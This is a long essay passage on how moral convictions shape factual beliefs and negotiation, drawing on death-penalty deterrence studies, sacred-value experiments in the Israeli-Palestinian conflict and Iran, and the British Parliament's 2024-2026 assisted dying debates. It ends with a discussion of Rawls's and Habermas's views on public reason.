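Beliefs about murderers can have the same effect. In 2005, when the U.S. Supreme Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, it said the features that make juveniles less culpable also suggest that they are harder to deter. Someone who thinks most murderers act on impulse will apply the same reasoning to adults and conclude that they deserve less punishment and are harder to deter. Someone who thinks murderers calculate will conclude the opposite on both points. Sunstein and Vermeule complained that the court had speculated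 about deterrence and ignored the studies, but the court's inference is sensible.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief Formation*, Ben Tappin warns researchers not to call a belief biased until they have shown that it departs from a clearly specified standard. This matters especially for deterrence. If the studies are as uninformative as the National Research Council's committee found, people who have read all of them can still reasonably disagree, depending on what they believed beforehand, but nobody can justify great confidence in either direction.

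Some people don't think it is a mistake to let morality influence a factual belief. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, by Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo, reports three studies of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to believe that a friend is guilty of a crime. Participants often treated a moral consideration as a legitimate reason to believe something that the evidence did not support. Loyalty may be a decent reason to give a friend the benefit of the doubt, but it is much harder to see why anyone would owe murder victims or prisoners a particular opinion about crime statistics.

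There is also evidence that people choose principles to suit a conclusion. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save a hundred others. In one version the man was Black and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic, and in the other he was white and they belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice the white man, and were more likely to cite the principle against killing when the victim was Black. Conservatives treated these two versions more evenly, but were more forgiving of unintended civilian deaths when the American military had caused them than when the Iraqi military had. So people sometimes start with sympathy for one side and fit both the rule and the facts to it, rather than starting with a rule and bending the facts to fit.

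Greene hoped that people with different moral instincts could settle their disputes by comparing outcomes. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, took Liu and Ditto's results as evidence against this hope. Claims about outcomes often rest on disputed data and guesses about behaviour, which makes it easy for a clever person to defend whatever conclusion she prefers. Kahan suspects that careful, reflective thinkers are more prone to this than others. Both sides of the death penalty debate, for example, accept deterrence as a measure in theory but interpret it differently in practice.

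### Asking about values first

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, studied the same influence without giving people any argument. In January 2020 they surveyed 1,863 Americans, divided into several groups, about migration, animal welfare, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. The 375 people in one group only rated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, such as "Animals feel less pain than humans". Another 385 people rated the same statements after saying how far they agreed with a moral statement on each topic, such as "It is wrong to eat animals". Any difference between these two groups' factual beliefs must come from chance or from having just thought about the moral questions.

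Overall, the two groups held similar factual beliefs, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The effect appeared when the researchers analysed people on the political left and right separately. The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning beliefs more favourable to the left's position. The averages are derived from the estimates in the 2021 version of the study by Barron and colleagues.

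| | Factual questions only | Moral questions first |
|---|---|---|
| People on the left | 3.59 | 3.67 |
| People on the right | 3.32 | 3.20 |
| Gap | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Thinking about the moral questions widened the gap by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, which is a small movement on the scale but about three-quarters of the gap's original size. Barron and colleagues argue that values probably have a larger influence than this, because people in the first group already had moral views and may have adjusted their factual beliefs to them long before the survey.

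The experiment has limits as evidence for moral coherence. Barron and colleagues compared people by political leaning, so the moral questions may have reminded participants of their party and led them to give its usual answers. The experiment did not cover the death penalty, and the change in beliefs did not substantially affect how much people gave to related charities. But the team found that money did not have the same influence on beliefs. People who knew they were about to decide whether to donate did not doubt the cause, even though doing so could have spared them some guilt.

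### What a refutation can change

We can adapt the model from the kidney survey to see what moral coherence implies for argument. Suppose a person's support for executions is *a* + *Q*, where *a* is a fixed moral reaction and *Q* is the number of murders the person believes each execution prevents. The person supports the death penalty if the total is above zero. The table shows four invented people before and after someone convinces them that executions deter nobody.

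| | Moral reaction *a* | Believed deterrence *Q* | Position now | Position if *Q* falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | +5 | 10 | Supports | Supports |
| Karin | −5 | 10 | Supports | Opposes |
| Leo | −5 | 0 | Opposes | Opposes |
| Mona | +5 | 0 | Supports | Supports |

Only Karin changes sides. If moral reactions had nothing to do with beliefs about deterrence, there would be many people like her. But people who dislike executions tend to think executions have fewer benefits, so most of those who believe in deterrence resemble Jonas. Jonas may have sincerely cited deterrence in every argument he ever had. When an opponent refutes that claim and he still supports the death penalty, she may think he is being dishonest, but his support never depended on it. Leo would still oppose executions if somebody proved that each one prevented four murders, and would change sides only if the number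 were above five.

Moral coherence is a tendency, and Mona is one of many exceptions. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of American adults favoured the death penalty for murder and 63 per cent said that it does not deter serious crime. At least 23 per cent, more than a third of supporters, must therefore have held both views. In the same survey, 78 per cent said that there was some risk of executing an innocent person, so at least 38 per cent favoured the death penalty while admitting that drawback.

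In a well-known 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting the opposite. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and both said they had become surer of their original view. Many people concluded that evidence makes such disputes worse, but Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran much larger experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found no such effect.

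*Death Penalty Beliefs*, a thesis by Miske (2019), found that correcting people's misconceptions about the death penalty reduced their support for it, especially when the information concerned errors in how the system works. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Liu and Ditto. Information about errors should also be more persuasive than information about deterrence, because a retributivist, who thinks the state should execute murderers because they deserve it, can ignore the murder rate but not the conviction of an innocent person, who does not deserve to die. At least 200 people sentenced to death by American courts since 1973 have later been exonerated, which gives retributivists a reason to worry under their own rule.

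Sunstein and Vermeule reply that murderers kill far more innocent people than executioners do, so wrongful executions do not settle the matter if the death penalty prevents enough murders. A retributivist who accepts this reply is judging executions by the lives they save instead of by what the prisoner deserves, so he needs the evidence of deterrence that the National Research Council's committee could not find.

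## Offers of compensation in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict: when a better deal makes things worse

People trying to end the Israeli-Palestinian conflict have often proposed money to make a painful compromise easier to accept. A series of experiments suggests that offering money makes the compromise harder to accept for people who regard the disputed land or right as beyond price.

### What bargaining theory predicts

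In the standard theory of bargaining, a negotiator accepts a compromise if its value to her, *V*, is greater than the value of continued conflict, *D*. If another country adds a payment worth *M* to her, she accepts if *V* + *M* is greater than *D*. She can always give the money away, so *M* is never below zero. The payment may be too small to change her mind, but it cannot make her reject a compromise she would have accepted without it.

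The kidney survey mostly fitted this pattern, since few respondents turned against payment as the number of transplants rose. But extra transplants save lives, which people on both sides of that debate value for moral reasons, whereas money in exchange for holy land is a different kind of benefit.

### Three versions of a peace deal

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested the theory on people with a direct stake in the conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state. They also surveyed 535 Palestinian refugees, who claim a right to return to their families' former homes inside Israel, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two armed Islamist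 movements.

All the participants opposed the compromises. To find those with protected values, the team asked whether a compromise could ever be acceptable, however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46 per cent said that Jews may never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 per cent said that compromise could never be acceptable on either Jerusalem or the right of return, and more than 80 per cent of the refugees said the same about the right of return. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists, though some may only have a very high threshold for compromise, like Grace in the kidney survey.

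The team then randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a deal. The table shows one set of deals for each group.

| | The compromise alone | With a material benefit | With a symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
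| Refugees | Palestinians get a state but give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians get a state but give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

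Each survey included a second experiment, in which the compromise was to recognise the other side's historic claims. The added benefit was money in the student survey and a life of peace and prosperity in the settler and refugee surveys.

The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to have no practical effect. For example, the settlers' deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so Palestinians giving up their claim to return would not change where anyone lived.

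### What made people angrier

The team measured how much anger and disgust each deal aroused, and how much support for violent opposition participants expected among their own side. When the deal included a material benefit, participants without a protected value were less angry and expected less support for violence, as bargaining theory predicts, while absolutists were angrier and expected more. This difference appeared in every experiment with settlers and students, with p-values no higher than 0.0065 for violence and 0.0025 for anger. Absolutist refugees also reacted badly to the added benefit, though the survey included at most about a hundred non-absolutist refugees for comparison.

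Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell to about half their level under the compromise alone. The odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack also fell by about half, and the odds that settlers would strongly support violence fell to a quarter. If 20 per cent of settlers had strongly supported violence under the bare compromise, for instance, about 6 per cent would have done so after the concession. The results for violence were less consistent than those for anger. The drop in settlers' average support for violence narrowly missed statistical significance, and the team reported no drop among students.

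Absolutists did not become more confident that the deal would bring peace or a Palestinian state, so greater optimism does not explain why the concessions worked.

The symbolic deals offered to settlers and refugees are also almost the same agreement. In both, Israel gives up its claim to the West Bank and Palestinians give up the right of return. Absolutists on each side were less angry about this exchange than about a deal in which only their own side gave up something sacred. Less anger doesn't mean they would accept the exchange, but a mediator could at least describe the same agreement to both sides.

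### Why a better offer can be an insult

Ginges and colleagues explain the backfire as a reaction to a taboo trade-off, like the indignation at the hospital administrator who weighed a boy's life against a million dollars. A settler who believes that God gave the land to the Jewish people may see a compromise for peace as a terrible loss, but if the mediator adds a billion dollars a year, the compromise looks like a sale of that land.

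This explanation fits money better than it fits some of the study's other benefits. In the second experiment with settlers, the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism, which is hardly a bribe, yet it still made absolutists angrier. Perhaps any emphasis on what the community would gain implied that it might weigh the gain against the sacred claim, and Anscombe's just person refuses even to begin such weighing.

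The amount can matter too. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes a 2005 survey that asked Palestinians about compensating the families of suicide bombers. Respondents found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable. In later interviews, they approved of a small sum for a family that had lost a wage earner or its house, but thought a large one would make it look as if the bomber had died for money. They were sensitive to quantity, but seem to have objected to measuring one kind of good in units of another.

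A defender of bargaining theory can reply that these reactions are rational. If a rival offers an enormous sum, it is sensible to suspect a trap. Someone who takes the money may also lose the respect of neighbours, who will say that he sold his country. Once we subtract these drawbacks, *M* can be negative. Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod object that calling every refusal a search for some greater benefit, such as honour or glory, lets the theory fit any behaviour without predicting any. That criticism is fair if the theorist adds the drawbacks afterwards. But a theorist could specify them beforehand, for example by predicting that a secret payment would cause less anger than a public one, and then run the experiment.

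### Iran's nuclear programme

Morteza Dehghani and his colleagues used online surveys about Iran's nuclear programme to test the suspicion that a generous offer hides a trap. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) reports the first, a survey of 75 Iranians about a deal in which Iran would end the programme and the United States would drastically cut its military aid to Israel. For half of them, the deal also included $40 billion from the European Union. Eight people said that Iran should never stop the programme, however great the benefits. Of these eight, those whose deal included the money predicted more anger among Iranians than those whose deal did not. Dehghani and colleagues defended the tiny sample by pointing out that only a large effect can reach statistical significance with so few people. But significant results from small samples also tend to exaggerate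 the true effect, and one or two unusual people could have produced this one.

In the second, much larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,997 Iranians. They asked 1,418 of them about nuclear energy and the rest about nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, both Iran and Israel would hand their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added the threat of further sanctions if Iran refused.

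Fourteen per cent of the people asked about energy treated it as a protected value. They reacted similarly to the money and the threat, so the researchers combined the two versions and compared them with the basic deal. The fall in approval was modest and significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). The rise in predicted anger was clearer (p = 0.013). Both results held when the researchers controlled for how misleading people thought the deal was, which counts against suspicion as the explanation.

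In the same study, Iranians without a protected value responded to neither the $40 billion nor the sanctions, so they didn't follow bargaining theory either. The backfire did not appear for nuclear weapons, which 13 per cent treated as a protected value. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians associate nuclear energy more closely with national sovereignty and religion. But only 75 people held the protected value about weapons, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. A direct comparison of energy with weapons also found no significant difference in the size of the backfire.

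Ginges and Atran found the backfire effect among students at Indonesian religious schools. Sonya Sachdeva and Medin found a more complicated pattern in India. Muslims who regarded the status of Kashmir as sacred resisted compromise more than other Muslims did, but Hindus who regarded it as sacred were more open to compromise than other Hindus. The pattern was reversed in the dispute over the site of the Babri Mosque, which Hindu extremists destroyed in 1992. So a declared protected value does not always make someone less flexible. Most of these studies come from one circle of collaborators, so independent replications would make the findings more secure.

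A warning can also confront people with a loss, without threatening sanctions. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* (2021) reports that a concrete warning about the future of Israel's democracy could change non-religious Israelis' attitudes towards the conflict. Such a warning sets one of the listener's values against another without putting a price on either.

### Apology first, money afterwards

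In *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007) report putting similar offers to political leaders in February 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a peace deal without a right of return, and refused more emphatically when they added American aid, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said an Israeli apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said he would consider two states if the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to one of them. He also wanted proof of sincerity and a border that kept missiles out of range of the main airport. Both men made a symbolic concession a condition for discussing material ones.

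Money is not always taboo. In 1951 Israel was desperately short of funds, but it refused to discuss reparations from West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then acknowledged the immeasurable suffering of the Jews, while insisting that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. Atran and Axelrod call the statement half-hearted, but it was enough for talks to begin. A payment can count as amends once the wrongdoer has apologized, but before that it may look like an attempt to buy the victim's silence.

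Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, reports that Hamas leaders said the right of return could remain non-negotiable in principle if Israel apologised, let a token number of refugees return and paid *diya*, the traditional compensation to victims and their heirs. Negotiators had come close to such a formula at Taba in January 2001. The Palestinians softened their demand that Israel accept full responsibility for the refugees once Israel was willing to accept some responsibility and let a limited number return. But the Israeli and American governments were about to change, and their successors did not continue the talks.

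An apology fails if its audience thinks it insincere. When U.S. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld apologised in 2004 to Iraqis whom American guards had abused at Abu Ghraib prison, he blamed a few soldiers and absolved American policy, and much of the Arab and Muslim world dismissed his words. An apology can also require the speaker to give up a great deal. Giving up the right of return, the symbolic gesture that calmed the settlers, enraged the refugees.

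### Would people do what they told the researchers?

The participants were responding to hypothetical deals, and predicting how others would behave is easier than fighting. But people have also refused real offers. The Lakota Sioux, many of whom are poor, have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which the U.S. government took from them in 1877. Shortly before Israel evacuated its settlements in Gaza in 2005, Atran's team asked settlers about the compensation the government was actually offering. They rejected it fiercely and became more willing to use violence against their own government. When the soldiers came that August, many settlers resisted but few if any took up arms, so what people say about violence probably overstates what they will do.

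Iran's government also accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. Material pressure did not prevent an agreement, but the deal let Iran keep producing nuclear energy, which the 14 per cent had said it must never give up.

Some people who say a value is protected may be bargaining, like a seller who says "never" while waiting for a higher price. Atran concedes that leaders on either side may have been posturing. But ordinary posturing doesn't explain very well why the offers backfired. A haggler should be pleased by a higher offer, even if he keeps holding out, whereas the absolutists became angrier. The leaders' answers look more like bargaining, since both men asked for further concessions as soon as the researchers offered a symbolic one.

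In 2025 President Donald Trump urged Gazans to make way for the redevelopment of the territory, and a plan reported in the American press that August would have given each person who left $5,000 and help with rent and food. Atran writes that turning Gaza into a centre for tourism and technology would, for Palestinians, mean ceasing to exist as a people, and would probably only inflame the conflict. This prediction is based on the earlier surveys and seems reasonable about anger. The surveys are less useful for predicting how many people would take the money. Those without a protected value were less hostile when a deal included a benefit, and someone who leaves a ruined city for safety need not give up the right to return, whereas the refugees' deal required them to give it up.

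### Moral conviction

Protected values are an extreme case of *moral conviction*, which the psychologist Linda Skitka and others have studied. A moral conviction is an attitude that its holder connects with basic beliefs about right and wrong, and researchers measure it by asking how strong the connection is. Moral convictions can favour compromise as well as oppose it. For example, Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who went to Jerusalem in 1977 to seek peace with Israel, called his mission "truly sacred".

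People with stronger moral convictions tend to be more active citizens. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka et al., 2021) describes an analysis of 21 data sets with 39,085 cases, in which people with stronger moral convictions about a cause or candidate were more likely to vote or campaign. The link was equally strong on the left and the right. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger convictions joined more protests and did more volunteer work for refugees.

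Moral conviction also helps people resist pressure. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) describes an experiment in which students discussed the torture of suspected terrorists with a group that unanimously disagreed with them. Students with stronger convictions were less likely to give way. Conviction protects supporters of torture from group pressure as much as it protects opponents.

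The same independence can weaken respect for fair procedures. In one experiment, people who were sure a defendant was guilty thought his death equally fair whether a court executed him after a proper trial or a vigilante killed him before the trial. In another, people who had just read about a legal decision that offended their convictions were more likely to steal the researchers' pen.

*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) links strong convictions to dogmatism, hatred of opponents and an unwillingness to compromise, though it deliberately focuses on the harm. *Moral Dimensions of Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2025) finds a paradox in the same research, which is that moral conviction encourages almost every kind of political action except talking to opponents, even though that is often what the cause needs.

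Much of this evidence is correlational, but some is experimental. Decety and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged everyday actions such as recycling. When asked whether an action was morally right, rather than whether it was practical or pleasant, people gave more extreme judgements and were more inclined to think that everyone should act the same way. This makes mediation difficult, because treating a dispute as moral may harden people who had been willing to trade, while treating it as commercial insults those who were not.

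It is also unclear whose agreement a mediator needs. Atran thinks sacred values define a group's identity, which suggests that a respected leader could reinterpret them for everyone. In three studies with American and Indian participants, Novak and Skitka found that people with strong moral convictions saw them as expressions of their own character, while loyalty to a group did not independently predict conviction. They asked about domestic political issues, not land that two peoples claim, so both accounts may be right about their own cases. But if conscience matters more than loyalty, followers may reject a compromise their leader has accepted.

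They may also reject a court's authority. When the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that states could decide whether to allow physician-assisted suicide, people with strong moral objections to the practice thought the ruling was unfair and not binding, while committed supporters of the practice thought the ruling was fair and binding. Their earlier views of the Court's legitimacy made little difference.

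## Assisted dying in the British Parliament: arguing in the other side's terms

Nobody needed the agreement of the Americans who refused in a survey to accept the Supreme Court's ruling on physician-assisted suicide, but in the British Parliament each side needed votes from people who did not share its principles. Helping someone to commit suicide is a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Between 2024 and 2026 the House of Commons debated whether to make an exception for dying people. The parties let their MPs vote as they wished, and speakers often chose arguments that the other side could accept.

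### A bill that passed and then failed

Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, proposed the exception in the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which would let adults whom doctors expected to die within six months ask for help to end their own lives. Nugent (2026), a campaigner who supports the change, describes the procedure in *UK End of Life Bill*. Two doctors would assess the patient at least seven days apart, a review panel would then examine the case, and the patient would normally wait another 14 days. An earlier version required a High Court judge to approve each death, but MPs replaced the judge with the panel.

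More than 160 members asked to speak in the opening debate on the assisted dying bill, according to Hansard's *House of Commons* (2024), the official record. The Commons backed the bill by 330 votes to 275 that day, and by 314 to 291 at its final vote in June 2025. In the House of Lords, peers tabled so many amendments that the bill ran out of time in April 2026, which its supporters called a filibuster.

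Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, then introduced almost the same bill. She had a tactical reason not to improve it, because under the Parliament Acts a bill that the Commons passes again in the same form can become law without the Lords' consent. On 11 September 2026, after a four-hour debate, MPs rejected her bill by 286 votes to 270 (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026).

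### Principles and outcomes on both sides

The parliamentary debates on assisted dying do not divide neatly into opponents who follow a rule against killing and supporters who add up suffering.

| | Argument from principle | Argument from outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| For the bill | A dying person has a right to decide how to die | The present law causes painful and lonely deaths, and it has no checks on pressure from relatives |
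| Against the bill | Nobody should help to end an innocent person's life, least of all a doctor or the state | Sick, disabled and poor people will feel pressure to die, and doctors will make mistakes |

Leadbeater opened the first debate by promising dying people "choice, autonomy and dignity" (Leadbeater, *2024 Speech on the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*). By June 2025 she was also arguing about safety, calling the bill "far safer" than the present law and pointing to its new offences, including coercion, which would carry up to 14 years in prison (Parallel Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate*, 2025). In 2026 the Labour MP Claire Hazelgrove told the Commons that her 61-year-old mother had ended her life alone at home because the law prevented her family from helping.

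Opponents combined the two kinds of reason just as freely. In *Statement from Fleur Anderson MP*, the Labour MP objected that the bill crossed a moral and legal line, and said she had also weighed its benefits against its harms. In Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Fox tells the Lords that the change would require a fundamental shift in the purpose of medicine. Ashley Dalton, an MP with incurable breast cancer, described being depressed after the diagnosis and wondering whether an early death would be fairer on everyone. Those feelings had since changed, but Dalton feared that someone else in the same state would choose to die under the bill.

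So deontologists and consequentialists can each take either side. A deontologist can oppose the bill because it permits help with killing, or support it because a person's life is hers to end. Kant condemned suicide, but in 1997 John Rawls, Thomas Nagel, Robert Nozick and Judith Jarvis Thomson, none of whom was a consequentialist, joined two other philosophers in asking the U.S. Supreme Court to recognise a right to assisted suicide. They accepted that a state may guard against mistakes and pressure, but denied that it may ban the practice altogether. The court rejected the claim unanimously. Consequentialists can disagree because they may make different estimates of how many people the law would relieve and how many it would endanger.

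Some figures count for or against the bill depending on the principle a person starts from. *Assisted dying bill's defeat is a victory for human dignity* (Zhu, 2026) cites a government assessment that raised the expected number of assisted deaths in the first ten years from 13,500 to more than 25,000. Someone who thinks a dying person has a right to choose would see these as people getting what they asked for, while someone who thinks it is wrong to help a person die would see each death as a wrong. A person who judges only by outcomes can't conclude much from the total without knowing how many of the patients would have chosen freely.

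### Would the vote change if someone repaired the flaw?

Archbishop Richard Moth, the leader of Catholics in England and Wales, called the bill both "wrong in principle" and "deeply flawed". Supporters can answer the second criticism by offering to amend the bill, but if assisted dying is wrong in principle, the amended bill would still be wrong.

We can test which objection a speaker's position depends on by asking whether the position would change if someone fixed the flaw. Moth's own words imply that his would not, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham's probably would. According to Christian Today's *MPs vote against assisted suicide in 'victory for hope, compassion and life'*, Burnham favours the principle but thinks the country must improve its patchy palliative care first. He abstained. Josh Fenton-Glynn, a Labour MP who spoke against the bill, feared that people in wealthy areas would have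 a comfortable death while the poor chose an early one. Better funding could meet that objection as well, though he might have others.

Other objections are harder to classify. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, said that when he predicts whether a patient has six months to live, he is wrong as often as he is right. Redrafting the bill would not improve his predictions. Parliament could drop the time limit, but that would open the law to many more people and alarm most opponents further. *British Parliament Defeats Bill to Legalize Assisted Suicide* (LifeNews, 2026) quotes a stronger objection from the chief executive of the campaign group Right To Life UK, who said that assisted suicide cannot be legalised safely. His claim rules out every repair in advance, although it sounds like a prediction about outcomes. It would be useful to ask him what evidence from abroad would persuade him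 that a law was safe. If no evidence would, his objection works as a principle.

The test shows whether a speaker's own position depends on the flaw, not whether the flaw is real or whether the speaker believes in it. Moth may sincerely think that the bill's flaws would be reason enough to reject it even if assisted dying were acceptable. Fixing them would not win his support, but if they are real, he is right to warn people who have no objection to assisted dying itself.

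To test whether a flaw would be enough on its own, we can ask whether the speaker objects to it elsewhere. Patients in England may already refuse treatment that keeps them alive, such as a ventilator, and relatives can press them to do so. Few opponents of the bill want a panel to approve each refusal. They may answer that refusing treatment lets the illness kill the patient, whereas assisted dying helps her kill herself. That distinction may be sound, but it is a principle about acts, not a worry about pressure. An opponent who cares only about outcomes would have to argue that pressure would be more common or more harmful under the bill, and evidence could support or weaken that claim.

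In June 2025 the Commons voted on New Clause 16, which would have excluded people from assisted dying if certain concerns substantially motivated their wish to die. CARE's *Assisted Suicide* (2025), published by a Christian group that opposed the bill, lists feeling like a burden, mental illness, disability, money and lack of treatment. MPs rejected the clause by 258 votes to 207, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025). The clause would have removed one of the opponents' objections, but someone who thinks the choice belongs to the patient has a reason to reject it, because a dying woman who wants to leave her savings to her children is still making her own choice.

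MPs accepted another change without a vote. Naz Shah, a Labour opponent of the bill, had proposed that nobody should qualify as terminally ill merely because they had stopped eating and drinking. She still voted against the bill, but she had several objections and MPs had met only one, so her vote does not prove that her concern was insincere.

In 2026 supporters could not make such changes without risking the use of the Parliament Acts. Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill falls*, thinks this may have contributed to the defeat. MPs who liked the idea but disliked the details had to accept the bill unchanged, vote against it or not vote.

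### Who changed sides, and why

| | November 2024 | June 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MPs for | 330 | 314 | 270 |
| All MPs against | 275 | 291 | 286 |
| Labour MPs for | 234 | 224 | 191 |
| Labour MPs against | 147 | 160 | 155 |

Jeffery's *Assisted dying* reports that 56 MPs changed their position between the first two votes, some in each direction. Peter Lamb, a Labour MP, had once considered proposing such a law himself. LabourList's *Three Labour MPs to change vote and oppose assisted dying bill* (2025) quotes him as saying that the arguments against it "stack up very quickly" once one turns to practical questions. His vote seems to have depended on the bill's flaws. Vicky Foxcroft supported assisted dying in 2015 but changed her mind after serving as Labour's shadow minister for disabled people. Right To Life UK reports her saying that most disabled people and their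 organisations oppose it.

The bill was defeated in 2026 much more because supporters were absent than because they changed sides. Compared with June 2025, votes for it fell by 44 and votes against fell by five. In *Assisted dying’s journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, Mullock (2026), a professor of health law, counted 37 Labour MPs who had voted for the bill in 2025 but did not in 2026. She declines to guess why individual MPs were absent, but suggests that Burnham's emphasis on care may have influenced some of them. His predecessor, Keir Starmer, had been personally sympathetic to the bill. If Mullock is right, some absent MPs objected to a problem that could be fixed. Before the vote, Preet Kaur Gill, a Labour opponent of the bill, appealed to such colleagues in *MPs would be right to vote against the assisted dying bill* (2026), arguing that the state of care made the answer "at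 the very least" not now.

Janet Daby changed sides after voting for Leadbeater's bill. She told the Commons that she had since had nightmares about dying and that her conscience was "not at peace". Her reason was agent-relative, since it concerned her own part in passing the law. But doubts about safety can trouble a conscience as much as a belief that the act is wrong, so we can't tell from her words whether better safeguards would have brought her back.

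Religion strongly predicted the vote, although speakers talked mostly about other things. Jeffery found that 76 per cent of non-religious MPs supported the bill, compared with 35 per cent of religious ones. Some religious opponents may have offered practical reasons for a position they held on other grounds. But people tend to believe that whatever they think is wrong also has bad results, as Liu and Ditto found with the death penalty, so these MPs could have been sincere about the dangers.

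### The case for reasons that others can share

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for offering reasons the other side can accept, in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and a 1997 essay on what he called public reason. Because a law binds people of every religion and of none, Rawls thought that citizens who help to make one on a fundamental matter owe each other reasons that all could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. An atheist cannot be expected to obey a law on the ground that life is a gift from God, but she can see why Parliament should protect a frightened patient from a greedy relative.

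In the 1997 essay, Rawls allowed religious people to bring religious reasons into public debate at any time, provided that they eventually offered public reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. Moth's two phrases could meet this condition if the flaws he had in mind justified rejecting the bill without appeal to his theology.

Supporters of assisted dying have to meet the same standard. Their claim that a dying person may decide how to die can rest on a political idea of citizens' freedom, which Rawls thought everyone could share. It can also rest on the belief that a good life is one a person directs until the end, which many religious people reasonably reject, just as atheists reasonably reject religious beliefs.

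The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Rawls had put too much of the burden on believers. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006), he argued that they may speak in religious terms in newspapers, churches and public meetings, even if they cannot find secular equivalents. In his view, only parliaments, courts and government offices must give reasons in language accessible to all. He wanted non-religious citizens to help with the translation, because religious traditions may contain moral insights that secular thinking has missed. His favourite example was the belief that God made human beings in his image, which people have translated into the equal dignity of every person.

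On Habermas's view, Moth could call the bill wrong in principle without further explanation, because he does not sit in Parliament. The 26 Church of England bishops in the Lords would need to translate their religious objections into secular terms.

In arguments about safeguards, translating a moral reason into terms the other side accepts is different from replacing it. Someone who believes that life is a gift might translate that belief by saying that illness doesn't make anyone's life less valuable, and that a state implies it does by offering death only to the dying. A non-religious listener can understand this objection and argue with it. If the believer talks about the panel's procedures instead, he has replaced his reason with another, and his real objection goes undiscussed.

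### When the speaker has another reason

Esther Rantzen, a broadcaster with terminal cancer who campaigned for the bill, complained in a 2025 letter to MPs that many opponents had undeclared religious beliefs and that no precautions would therefore satisfy them. Jess Asato, a Labour opponent, replied that this was insulting to the disabled people and professionals who had raised concerns about the bill.

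Both women had a point. If Rantzen was right about some opponents, supporters wasted their time by adding more safeguards for people who would never vote yes. But supporters can easily come to suspect everyone who makes the same argument. A disabled person who fears pressure from doctors may find that they treat her fear as a religious objection. Lord Falconer, who later sponsored the bill in the Lords, had said in 2024 that Shabana Mahmood, then the justice secretary, was motivated by religious beliefs that she should not impose on others. Mahmood had openly declared her belief in the sanctity of life, but she had also given a non-religious reason, that the state should not offer death as a service, and pointing to her religious motive did not answer it.

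Philosophers disagree about how much a motive matters. Robert Audi argued that citizens should not support a coercive law unless they have an adequate secular reason and that reason is enough to motivate them. The archbishop passes Audi's standard only if the flaws would have moved him by themselves. Rawls's condition is about whether the public reasons justify the conclusion, although he also expected citizens to believe sincerely that they do. Nicholas Wolterstorff rejected both approaches, arguing that many religious people think they ought to base their political decisions on their faith, so asking them to find another basis interferes with how they practise it.

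Rawls described a practice he called reasoning from conjecture, which avoids some of these difficulties. A person may argue from premises she does not hold, to show people who do hold them that they can accept her conclusion, as long as she says openly that she is doing this. An opponent of assisted dying could say, "I would vote against any bill of this kind, but you need not share my view to see that this one puts depressed patients at risk." Supporters of the bill would then know that better safeguards might persuade the listeners but not the speaker.

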